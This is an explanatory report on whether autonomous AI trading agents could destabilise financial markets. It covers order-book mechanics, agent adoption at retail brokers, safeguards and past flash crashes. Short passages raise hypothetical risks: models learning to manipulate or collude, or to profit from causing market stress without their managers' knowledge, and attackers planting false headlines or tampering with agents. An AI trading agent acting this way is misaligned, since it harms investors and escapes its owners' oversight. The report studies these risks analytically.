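# Could autonomous AI agents destabilize financial markets, and would existing safeguards hold?

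## What does it take to destabilize a market?

Most large financial markets now run on computers. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, reports that many firms already rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. A newer kind of program, the AI trading agent, is now entering these markets. It uses a learned model to choose and place trades without a person approving each one. Central banks have started to ask whether these agents could cause or deepen a crash. Breeden (2026) asked in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, whether markets need mechanisms to limit or stop trading everywhere at once if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

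How worried to be depends on how a price falls in the first place, and that is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

### How a sale moves a price

Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) report in *Limit Order Books* that more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell an asset, with prices and quantities. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. Traders who can wait add an offer to the list, while those who want to trade immediately take the best offer on the other side. If that offer is too small to fill the order, the rest of the order moves on to the next best.

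Suppose the buy side of the book for some company's shares looks like this, first in full and then after buyers have withdrawn half of what they offered at each price:

| Price offered | Shares wanted, full book | Shares wanted, halved book |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 200 | 100 |
| $9.99 | 300 | 150 |
| $9.98 | 500 | 250 |
| $9.95 | 400 | 200 |
| $9.90 | 600 | 300 |

An investor now sells 900 shares at once. In the full book, 200 sell at $10.00, 300 at $9.99 and the last 400 at $9.98. The best remaining offer to buy is $9.98, so the price has dropped two cents, or 0.2%, and the seller has received $11 less than if all 900 shares had sold at $10.00.

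In the halved book, the same sale uses up the offers at the top four prices, and the remaining 200 shares sell at $9.90. The price has dropped ten cents, or 1%, and the shortfall is $36.50, though the company's value has not changed. With half the offers gone, the price falls five times as far because the offers below $9.98 are further apart. If equal offers had been spaced one cent apart all the way down, halving them would only have doubled the fall.

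Price impact is how far a given quantity of buying or selling moves the price. Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. The economist Albert Kyle, whom Gould and colleagues cite, split liquidity into tightness (how little it costs to buy and then immediately sell), depth (how large an order it takes to shift the price) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers from a random shock). The table shows only depth. Whether the ten-cent fall matters to anyone besides the seller depends on resiliency. If new buyers turn up within seconds, hardly anyone will notice.

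Many of the waiting offers come from market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. The gap compensates them for the risk of getting stuck with shares nobody wants and the risk of trading with someone who knows more than they do. Both risks grow when prices swing. A market maker that has just bought several hundred shares in a falling market is losing money on them, so it sensibly responds by offering to buy fewer shares, offering a lower price or no longer making offers. Each firm that does this protects itself but moves the market from the middle column of the table toward the right-hand one.

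Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, give rough numbers for how selling and buying move the price in a simulated market for one asset worth $100. In calm conditions, each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004. This effect grows up to fivefold with the volatility of the previous minute. They chose this rule because offers thinned out in the same way in the 2010 US flash crash, a steep fall in price that largely reverses within minutes or hours. A net sale of 300 shares therefore lowers the price by 12 cents in calm conditions and by up to 60 cents in turbulent ones. Buyers who think the asset is underpriced push the price back up. For every dollar the price is below $100, they buy 80 shares a second, enough in calm conditions to close about 3% of the gap each second.

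A market becomes unstable when there is more selling than the usual buyers will absorb. A sale lowers the price, buyers respond by withdrawing offers, and the next sale of the same size lowers the price further. This loop gets stronger if the falling price triggers more sales, either because programs sell when prices drop or because lenders demand more collateral. Sales that a holder must make at any price are called forced selling. A very large sale can start the loop, and so can a fairly ordinary one that comes after buyers have withdrawn their offers.

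### Three kinds of trading program

The oldest kind of trading algorithm places orders by rules its programmers fixed in advance. One common type splits a pension fund's large sale into small pieces and spreads them over the day, so that the fund gets close to the day's average price. Another keeps offers in the order book and withdraws them when the price of a related asset moves. Such programs read chiefly prices and quantities from the exchange's data feed, though some also scan headlines for key words. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the messages traders sent to a stock exchange, including failed attempts, to identify races in which several firms try to act on the same price at the same moment. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies, most commonly lasting 5 to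 10 millionths of a second. No person can intervene that quickly, but people wrote the rules, and after an accident an investigator can find the line of code responsible.

Reinforcement-learning traders have no such line. They learn by trial and error, repeating what has earned reward, so the designers choose the reward and the program works out the behavior. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (Zimmer and Costa, 2025) describes a market maker trained this way. It uses the offers at several levels of the order book, its own stock of shares and a few price indicators to decide how far from the current price to place its buy and sell offers, and how many shares to put in each. Each decision takes about 2.9 milliseconds, which is much slower than the races in London shares but too fast for a human to notice.

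The program's reward is −e^(−γP), where P is trading profit minus a penalty for holding a large stock of shares, and γ sets the program's aversion to risk. With γ at 1 and P starting at 0, a loss of one unit lowers the reward by 1.72 and a gain of one unit raises it by only 0.63, so the program learns to put more weight on avoiding losses than on making profits. The formula doesn't specify when to keep offering to buy in a falling market. That depends on the program's training, which usually takes place in a simulator. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) tested a more elaborate market maker, which spreads orders over several price levels, against simulated traders who act at random and others who follow short-term imbalances between buying and selling. Its designers would learn how it behaves among other kinds of traders by running it. Banks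 and dealers use reinforcement learning mainly to time orders and adjust the prices they quote to clients. In the trading system that FMSB describes, fixed limits on price, size and position apply to the learned model's orders before they reach the market.

The newest kind is the LLM agent, built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can read news, reason in words and call tools such as a brokerage account. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a common loop. The agent takes in news, company filings, social media posts, prices and sometimes images of charts. It consults a memory of earlier trades, reasons through a decision, sends the order and stores the outcome for next time.

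LLM agents are slow to make decisions. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several LLM roles (analysts, researchers, a trader, risk managers) confer before a trade. In its fastest configuration, the median decision took more than 240 seconds, tens of millions of times as long as a race between fast algorithms. An agent that makes a single call to a model can answer in seconds, but that is still far too slow to compete in such races. FMSB gives the example of a currency dealer that uses LLMs to turn news into a signal but, because of the delay, keeps their output several steps away from clients and trading venues. The delay rules LLM agents out of some jobs, such as high-speed market making, but many of them could still read the same headline and sell within the same four minutes, which is long enough for a crash.

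It is harder to say who set an LLM agent's behavior, because it depends on the company that trained the model, the builder who wrote the instructions, the customer who chose the goal and whoever wrote the news the agent reads. Wang and Saxena gave three models identical instructions and identical market snapshots. With no news to react to, gpt-5.6-luna never traded. DeepSeek's model sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. Google's Gemini model bought after falls in up to 67% of cases when it had just acquired its shares. Nobody wrote rules for these behaviors, so a builder who swaps one model for another also changes the trading strategy, possibly without realizing it.

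An LLM can also feed a signal to a fixed-rule algorithm or write the algorithm's code, and the combination trades at the algorithm's speed.

### Three grades of harm

"Destabilize" covers outcomes of very different severity. The mildest is a price dislocation that reverses, in which the price moves suddenly for no lasting reason and then returns. A flash crash is an extreme example. The losses fall on people who traded during the move, and much of what they lose goes to whoever took the other side of their trades. In the halved book above, the seller loses $36.50, while a shareholder who didn't trade loses nothing.

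A worse outcome is the ruin of a single firm, when a program loses more than its owner can bear. This happened to Knight Capital, a US trading firm, in 2012. The firm's owners and lenders lose money and its customers have to go elsewhere, but the market keeps working, and sometimes prices barely move.

The most serious kind of instability is a crisis that stops markets or lenders from working. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (April 2025), shocks reach the wider economy by damaging institutions or markets that everyone depends on, or by interrupting vital services such as payments. The market for UK government bonds is an example. It finances the government and provides a benchmark for pricing company bonds, and firms borrow cash against the bonds every day. Two past episodes exposed weaknesses in this part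 of finance, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), though neither began with a trading program. They were the "dash for cash" of March 2020 and the trouble in autumn 2022 among funds that help pension schemes match their future obligations.

The main difference between a dislocation and a crisis is borrowed money. Lenders have little time to act on a price that drops for ten minutes and recovers, but if it stays down long enough for them to call for cash, borrowers have to sell, other prices fall, and more borrowers come under pressure. The Bank of England says this can happen even when each firm manages its own risks well, because no firm has reason to consider how its sales affect everyone else. So proof that AI agents can cause a dislocation, which is fairly easy to find, is weak evidence that they could cause a crisis.

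### Four routes and three safeguards

AI agents might do any of this in four ways. Each must either add to the selling or remove the offers, the two sides of the table above.

The simplest way to destabilize a market is through one faulty program. Because of a bug, or conditions unlike anything in its training, the program sends orders its owner never wanted, repeating the 900-share sale a thousand times. The Bank of England expects AI models to have particular trouble with unprecedented shocks, which is also when the order book is thinnest.

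Many agents acting alike can destabilize a market even if none of them malfunctions. Herding means many traders taking the same side at the same time, either by copying one another or by reacting alike to the same information. The Bank of England sees widespread reliance on a few models or data sets as a possible cause. Traders can herd by withdrawing orders as well as by placing them. FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two dealers independently use reinforcement-learning programs to make markets in the same corporate bonds. Both programs respond to the same signal by pulling back at once, and the price drops sharply without any unusual seller.

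A program could also learn to collude or manipulate the market because doing so is profitable, even though nobody asked it to. Tacit collusion, or keeping profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, would mostly make trading more expensive by widening spreads, and is unlikely to cause a crash by itself. Manipulation is the more direct danger. The Bank of England raises the possibility that models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely, without their managers' intention or awareness.

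The last route is a deliberate attack. Wang and Saxena distinguish between tampering with the information that agents read, such as by planting a false headline, and tampering with the agents themselves. Either can make other people's agents sell when the attacker wants them to.

Three layers of safeguards help keep markets stable. Inside the trading firm, pre-trade controls block orders that exceed set size, price or capital limits before they reach the market, and a kill switch cancels a program's open orders and stops it from trading. At the exchange, circuit breakers stop or limit trading when prices move too far, which gives buyers time to return. Across the market, regulators and exchanges conduct surveillance, searching order and trade records for misconduct so they can stop it and punish those responsible.

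## How much trading do AI agents do today?

How much AI agents could move a market depends on how much they trade. The agents that small investors use control very little money compared with the size of the stock market. Banks and trading firms move far more, and machine-learning models already influence some of their orders, but the best account of what those firms do gives no figures.

### Banks and trading firms

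FMSB's review covers wholesale markets, where banks, funds and dealers trade with one another. Some of the AI it describes does not trade, such as software that reads a client's chat message and fills in a trade ticket. FMSB members most often cite models that estimate, for example, trading volume or the chance that a client will accept a quoted price. These estimates feed into a larger system, where a conventional program places the order. Other models make part of the trading decision, such as which exchange gets an order or how to split it up. Many firms were already using models this way on a large scale before the recent advances in AI.

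LLMs play only an indirect role in trading. As far as FMSB understands, no firm uses generative AI (models that produce text or other new content) to trade directly, and no AI in wholesale trading has full autonomy.

"Full autonomy" is a high bar, though. FMSB uses the term for a system that operates without a person approving each order. People still supervise it and can step in, and fixed limits outside the model check what it does. A reinforcement-learning program that adjusts a currency dealer's prices all day without a person checking each one is close to an AI trading agent, even if the dealer tightly limits what it can do. So the review is good evidence that LLMs were not running trading desks in early 2026, but much weaker evidence that learned models were not making trading decisions.

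Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. Her footnote for the claim cites FMSB, so the central bank's reassurance and the industry's rest on the same evidence. That evidence has some weight because it comes from people who run these systems, but FMSB gathered it through discussions with its own members and doesn't say how many firms, models or orders it covers. The members also have a stake in the answer, since FMSB goes on to say in its review that it sees no clear need for separate rules for AI. Hedge funds outside the membership may use AI quite differently, and one with a profitable LLM strategy would have good reason to keep it secret.

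According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 55% of the AI uses that firms reported involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those, or about one in eight of all reported uses, were semi-autonomous. These figures don't separate trading from other uses such as fraud detection, and the survey predates the current generation of agents.

### Agents in ordinary brokerage accounts

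More is known about small investors, mainly because brokers advertise how fast their new products are growing. In May 2026, Robinhood, a US brokerage popular with small investors, began letting customers connect an outside AI agent to a special account (Robinhood, 2026). The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI programs use outside services. The customer puts money into the account and tells the agent what to do with it.

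Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests instructions that users can give an agent. One is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day, which a trading algorithm from twenty years ago could do. Another is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry. The agent is new because the model chooses the companies in this second case.

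The Information, a technology news site, reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. Robinhood (2026) announced that over 150,000 customers had one by September 29. That was still only around half of 1% of the company's customers.

At the same event, Robinhood unveiled agents built into its app, so customers no longer need to set up a connection. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. The "millions" in the headline refers to people who will be able to use the agents, not current users. Robinhood is also making one OpenAI model free until the end of the year, which gives new users a reason to choose the same model.

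Other brokers offer similar products, though they use the word "agent" for different things. Finder's *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026* lists five brokers with live products. Robinhood, Webull and moomoo let customers connect an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT. Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps and use it to build rules-based strategies. According to FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, a Public customer describes a task in plain language and the software carries it out when the stated conditions are met. This is closer to a conventional trading algorithm with a chat interface.

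Robinhood's 150,000 accounts are an upper limit on the number of customers whose agents traded freely through its official connection at that date, and the true number is probably well below that. Some customers seem to use the accounts mostly for research, a Robinhood executive told The Information in July, and others were testing agents against each other to see which did best. Some customers presumably approve every trade, so a person still makes the final decision.

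### What the agents may do

Robinhood's main limit on agents is a separate account. An agent connected from outside can see all of a customer's accounts, holdings and past orders, but it can trade only with the money in that separate account. The customer gets a notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. In the version inside the app, the customer must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. An outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to.

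These limits protect the customer's other savings quite well, but they do much less for the market because each applies to one customer at a time. A hundred thousand agents could all sell the same stock within the same few minutes without any of them breaking a limit. Robinhood also says that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents, though it still has the legal duties of any broker handling orders. In its launch announcement, Robinhood promises the one-tap disconnect but also warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time." Disconnecting is easy only if the customer is awake and watching.

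Limits on agents have also loosened quickly. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* at first restricted agents to buying shares and selling shares they already held. By July they could trade options, contracts whose value depends on the price of a share, and the company was planning to add crypto. In September it announced Loops, standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, around the clock if the customer wants.

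Interactive Brokers, a brokerage with many professional and active traders among its clients, has also given AI more freedom to trade. Chmiel (2026), in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*, reported that when the firm opened its accounts to Claude in June, clients still had to approve every order, and presented this as the guardrail that set the firm apart from rivals. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* now advertises "Autonomous Trading," in which the AI trades on criteria the client has set, inside a walled-off part of the account. So a broker's current limits are a poor guide to what its agents will be able to do in a year.

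### How large is the flow?

In October Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that customers held more than $250 million in agent accounts, according to a Chinese translation of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion in customer assets on the platform.

The money customers have given agents works out to roughly $1,700 each, based on the 150,000 customers of a month earlier. Customers of Robinhood's separate automated investing service, which manages portfolios for a fee, had an average of about $5,600 in it by late April. People seem to be giving agents money they can afford to experiment with.

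The money in Robinhood's agent accounts is tiny compared with daily trading in US shares. Assume that $500 billion of US shares change hands in a day, which is a rather low estimate. If agents traded every dollar in those accounts once that day, they would make up 0.05% of trading. Trading the same money ten times would raise their share to 0.5%, but most of those purchases and sales would cancel out.

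Agents' potential to cause a crash depends on how much they could sell, net of what they buy. If they can sell only shares they already hold, the most they could sell is about $250 million, the amount in their accounts. Options could lead to more selling than that. When a customer buys options that pay off if a share falls, the dealer who sold them may hedge by selling shares, and that sale can be much larger than what the customer paid.

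Agents could also matter more in particular stocks and at particular hours than the averages suggest. Suppose they put a tenth of their money, $25 million, into one small company whose shares normally trade at a rate of $5 million a day. Selling that stake would equal five days of normal trading, and if the agents all tried to sell in an afternoon, the price would fall a long way. Robinhood's suggestion of hunting for little-known companies points agents toward this sort of stock. Robinhood also already lets customers trade hundreds of stocks through the night on weekdays, and it plans to add weekends. Agents can trade at those hours, when many of the people and firms that would normally buy from them are asleep. Agents that make up a negligible share of trading in Apple at noon could therefore be a noticeable part of the market for an obscure stock at 3 a.m.

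AI agents could come to control much more money, though not overnight. The money in their accounts would have to double four times to reach 1% of Robinhood's customer assets, or about $4 billion. That would take a little under a year if the money grew as fast as the number of customers with accounts did over the summer. Even then, the total would be small for the market as a whole. Growth could quite possibly slow well before that point, since the first people to sign up for something like this are usually the keenest. Agents could control large sums sooner if professional firms let LLM agents place orders, because those firms already manage so much money.

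No published figure gives the number of trades AI agents make. Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per customer with an account. But a tool use can be a request for a price or a balance as easily as an order, so the number mostly shows that agents check the market often. Robinhood's share and options trading each grew by about 50% over the year to the third quarter, but the published results don't show how much of that growth, if any, came from agents.

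Exchanges would find it hard to measure agents' share of trading, because an order in the book shows a price and a quantity but not whether an agent sent it. Counting official agent accounts would miss the agents that trade without one. When Robinhood launched its connection for agents, it marketed it as a replacement for the "workarounds or unofficial APIs" that people were using elsewhere, meaning unsanctioned ways for a program to get into a brokerage account.

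The prices market makers pay Robinhood for AI agents' orders might give indirect evidence of how the agents trade. Market makers pay for customers' orders because they expect to earn the spread, and The Information points out that they do best when small investors' trades don't signal a broader move in the market. If agents turned out to be fast at trading on news, market makers would probably pay less for their orders. In July it was likely too early for market makers to judge.

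Crypto is moving the same way. The crypto exchange Coinbase announced a service for agents in June, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. Robinhood has said it also intends to let agents trade event contracts, which are bets on future events bought and sold in prediction markets. Counting automated accounts in these markets would not show how much AI agents trade, because a bot may be a program with fixed rules. It would be more useful to know what share of the standing offers to trade comes from agents, because many tokens and contracts have few offers.

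### Has an AI agent disrupted a market yet?

Simple arithmetic should be the first check on any story about trading by AI agents. For example, a 2.3% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would erase more than a trillion dollars. If a website claimed that agents had caused such a fall and wiped out $500 million, the two numbers could not both be right. An error that basic would make the rest of the account worthless as evidence.

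FMSB said in February that AI did not cause past flash crashes, and it treated the dangers of autonomous agents interacting with one another as a future risk. Breeden also treated the danger as a future one in June, when she warned that agents responding alike could amplify volatility. Neither named a disruption that AI agents had caused, which is reasonable evidence that none large enough to concern a central bank had happened by the middle of 2026. But this evidence covers only the first month of Robinhood's agent accounts, and neither source set out to look for small episodes, such as a sharp move in a single minor stock.

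Small episodes would be the easiest to miss. Robinhood says its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did, so it could probably reconstruct one bad trade. But to show that agents caused a sudden fall in a stock, an investigator would need the same information from every broker and trading firm that sold it, and would have to work out which sales started the fall and which were reactions to it.

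## What caused past flash crashes?

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Researchers still disagree about the cause, even though government economists later had the account number behind every trade in the market where the fall began. AI agents were not involved, but the crash is the best-documented case of ordinary trading programs leaving a huge market with almost no buyers while most of the programs were doing what their owners wanted.

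### May 6, 2010

The official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, is a joint report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US shares. Their staffs published the main findings that September.

The crash centered on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. Each contract was worth roughly $55,000 at the time. The E-mini's price usually moves slightly before the prices of the shares in the index.

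At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when investors were nervous and offers to buy had already thinned out, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Researchers later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. It used a trading algorithm set to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

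Linking sales to volume makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. Over the previous three days, traders had exchanged about 5,900 E-minis a minute on average. At that rate, the algorithm would have taken well over two hours to sell its full order. On May 6, it sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen and a half minutes, five times as fast as it would have at the average volume.

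At first there were enough buyers. They included long-term investors, high-frequency traders (firms that trade very quickly and rarely hold anything for long), and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling from Chicago to New York.

Then the high-frequency traders reached the limit of what they were willing to hold and began to sell too. According to the joint report, they bought and resold contracts among themselves so quickly that they traded over 27,000 in the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, about half the total volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This raised trading volume, which the algorithm used to set its pace, without adding lasting buyers.

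By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. At its average pace, the fund's algorithm alone would have sold that many in 24 seconds.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard triggers when stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a set level, would push the price more than six index points, or about half a percent. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopens with an auction. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. It had fallen 5.1% in about 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% in the next 23.

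The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, nearly three times as fast as while the price was falling, but the price rose because buyers had come back. So the fund's selling can't explain the fall by itself.

Many individual shares hit their most extreme prices after the futures had begun to recover. The price swings had caused many firms' trading systems to pause, while small investors' stop orders were still triggering sales at whatever price was available. For some of those sales, the only offers left were placeholders that market makers had posted at absurd prices and never expected anyone to accept. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. At one point Apple traded at almost $100,000 a share.

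Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, which spared many small investors from losses, but anyone who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price still bore the loss.

### Who or what was to blame?

The joint report attributes the crash to a jittery market and one large, crudely automated sale. The same fund company had sold as many contracts before without a crash, but the regulators note that the earlier sale took more than five hours and allowed for price and time. In their view, the method of selling did more damage than the size of the sale. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately, but economists who examined the fund's own records found that about half of its orders were of this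 kind.

Many investors blamed high-frequency traders for the May 6, 2010, flash crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, tested that idea with CFTC records that identify the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6. Using only the three days before the crash, they looked for accounts that traded often but kept their holdings close to zero. They classified the 16 busiest as "High Frequency Traders" and the remaining 190 or so as "Market Makers."

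The 16 fast accounts did about a third of all E-mini trading, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on May 6 or before. During the fall, long-term sellers sold almost 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, far more than the fast accounts were going to absorb. The fast accounts didn't panic, either. The relationship between their holdings and the price barely changed, but it did change for the slower market makers.

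Even on the days before the crash, the 16 fast accounts were very good at selling just before the price fell, which left slower traders holding contracts that had just lost value. They made 34% of all sales that filled a waiting offer to buy. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts sold before the price dropped a step, and 15% for the first 100 sold at the new price. On a calm day, this selling only moves the price a little sooner, but in a falling market it gives slower firms a good reason to stop buying. The fast accounts also sold off about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, as the price dropped sharply.

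An early version of the study concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues led with the narrower claim that these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Monitoring for unusual behavior might therefore miss dangerous programs.

Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, start the story earlier. One-sided trading can be a sign that market makers are dealing with people who know more than they do. To measure it, the three economists divided trading into equal blocks of volume, estimated how much of each block came from buyers and how much from sellers, and averaged the imbalance:

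VPIN = average of |buys − sells| ÷ (buys + sells)

"The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'" (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) found that a measure called Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading (VPIN) rose in the hours and days before the crash of May 6, 2010. VPIN averages the imbalance between buying and selling over blocks of equal trading volume. A block with 700 contracts of selling and 300 of buying scores 0.4. The paper suggests that the crash might have been avoided if market makers had stayed in the market.

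Lopsided trading is a plausible explanation for why the order book was so thin, but VPIN has done less well as a warning signal. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that it reached its record high after the crash and was a poor predictor of short-run volatility. A second critique, *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, attributed its apparent success to its use of price moves to sort trades into buys and sells, which makes a volatile market look one-sided almost by construction. Easley and colleagues published a reply to the first critique in 2012. Trading may well have been lopsided that morning, but VPIN probably couldn't distinguish it from other busy mornings, as a useful alarm would need to.

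Other research looks at the links between markets. E-minis and SPY, a fund whose shares track the S&P 500, are nearly the same product, so arbitrageurs normally keep their prices together. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, argue that this arbitrage broke down. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices diverged across trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were also the first to fall. At the widest gap, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. Too few did, so the fund selling E-minis could sell only to buyers already in the futures market. The estimated cost to that fund was between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the whole order.

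Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive," which seems right. Arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices were already moving too fast to trust, which would make the broken link partly an effect of the crash. Arbitrageurs can't have been absent throughout, since Kirilenko and colleagues found that accounts probably engaged in arbitrage took on most of the excess selling.

### The Sarao case

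Five years after the crash, the US government also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in suburban London. According to the charges, he was spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. He kept large sell orders in the book, far enough above the market price that nobody would accept them. Such orders are meant to make other traders expect a fall and sell or withdraw. According to The London Economic, he earned nearly a million dollars on May 6.

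Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, according to his lawyers, Dechert (2020). He admitted that he had tried to mislead other traders but not that he had caused the crash, and without a trial no court had to decide whether he had. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he originally faced 22 counts with a combined maximum of 380 years. Prosecutors asked the judge not to send him back to jail because he had helped them find other market cheats. He got a year of home detention on top of the four months he had already spent in a London jail.

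Sarao probably didn't cause the 2010 flash crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every change to the top ten price levels of the E-mini order book, to the millisecond. Sell orders did build up well away from the market price in the hour before the crash, which fits what Sarao was doing. But on the days they sampled, buildups that deep in the book had almost no relationship with later price moves, whereas experts working for the government had found a significant effect.

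Sarao used the same trick on many other days and the market didn't crash, which is another reason to doubt that he caused this crash. That argument has limits, because the trick could have had a larger effect in a market that was already unsettled. Aldrich and colleagues concede that a program may have been reading offers deep in the order book and may have pulled out because of them, and that nobody can now disprove this. Even so, they think neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the result. They conclude that the unsettled market and the fund's sale are enough to explain the crash.

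| Explanation | Evidence used | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One price-blind sale in a thin market (CFTC and SEC) | Trading records and interviews with traders | The same algorithm sold faster during the recovery |
| Fast traders worsened the fall (Kirilenko and colleagues) | The account behind every E-mini trade over four days | The records omit orders that never traded |
| One-sided trading drove out market makers (Easley and colleagues) | Estimated buying and selling per block of volume | The measure peaked after the crash |
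| Links between markets broke (Menkveld and Yueshen) | Price gaps between venues and the fund's own trades | The break may have been a symptom |
| Spoofing (US government) | Sarao's orders and expert analysis | Orders deep in the book hardly moved prices |

Most of these explanations are compatible. The crash may have required a thin order book, a seller who ignored the price, fast firms that sold ahead of slower ones, and broken links between markets. Spoofing is the factor least needed to explain it.

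It is unclear whether the five-second pause ended the crash, although it gets the credit because the price turned as soon as it was over. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades were reaching the public data feed with growing delays as the price fell. Once the delay hit 90 seconds, the feed began labeling those trades as late, and the recovery began right away. If stale prices had frightened firms out of the market, the labels may have brought them back by clearing up the confusion. The pause and the labeling came so close together that the data can't separate their effects, and the researchers call their finding preliminary.

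### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

After the 2010 crash, similar events hit other markets. On October 15, 2014, the price of US government bonds, perhaps the most heavily traded bonds in the world, shot up. On October 7, 2016, the British pound plunged against the dollar just after midnight in London.

| | S&P 500 futures, 2010 | US Treasuries, 2014 | Sterling, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Down 5.1% | Ten-year yield down 0.16 percentage points, a price rise of about 1.4% | Down about 9% |
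| Duration | 13 minutes down, 23 up | 12 minutes up and back | Minutes down, with most of the loss recovered in about ten |
| Official finding | A large automated sale in a thin market | No single cause | Several causes, no clear main one |
| What stopped it | Five-second halt, then buyers returned | Sellers returned without a halt | Buyers returned; a pause in futures may have made things worse |

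The ten-year Treasury's 1.4% price jump was smaller than the other moves, but it was unusual because Treasury prices normally move little and no important news came out during those twelve minutes. Five US agencies investigated, and their *Joint Staff Report* (2015) did not find a trigger. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, and trading was very heavy. Offers in the order book had been shrinking before the jump began. As the price rose faster, banks that deal in Treasuries quoted wider spreads, and some briefly stopped offering to sell. Fast trading firms stayed in the market but offered smaller quantities, while their own buying helped push the price up.

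A 2017 investigation of the sterling crash by a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements identified several possible causes. Few people trade pounds at the hour when the crash happened, and the staff on duty were less experienced at judging which algorithms suited the conditions. Dealers who had sold options on the pound had to protect themselves by selling more pounds as the price fell. The fall also triggered stop orders. A news story about the French president's tough line on Brexit appeared at around the same time, but it hardly justified a 9% fall.

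The CME paused sterling futures, as it had paused the E-mini in 2010, but most currency trading takes place elsewhere and continued. Some firms relied on the futures price to value the pound, and they seem to have stopped quoting when it was no longer available. A halt in one market can therefore remove buyers from another, so the five-second pause that appeared to work so well in 2010 may not work as well elsewhere.

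The three events had much in common. In 2010 the fund's algorithm had to trade more or less regardless of price, as did option dealers and stop orders in 2016. The Treasury report never identified an equivalent, so the pattern is weakest there. In all three events, the market was already thin or thinned out as prices moved, and it all happened too fast for potential bargain hunters to decide to buy.

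### What would be different with LLM agents?

An LLM agent could improve on the fund's algorithm by checking the price, finding no news that explains a 5% drop, and stopping the sale. A much simpler program with a minimum price could also have stopped selling, but the fund company didn't use one. Even an agent that makes a sensible decision to sell might pass the order to a volume-following algorithm like the one used in 2010, which would sell without regard to price.

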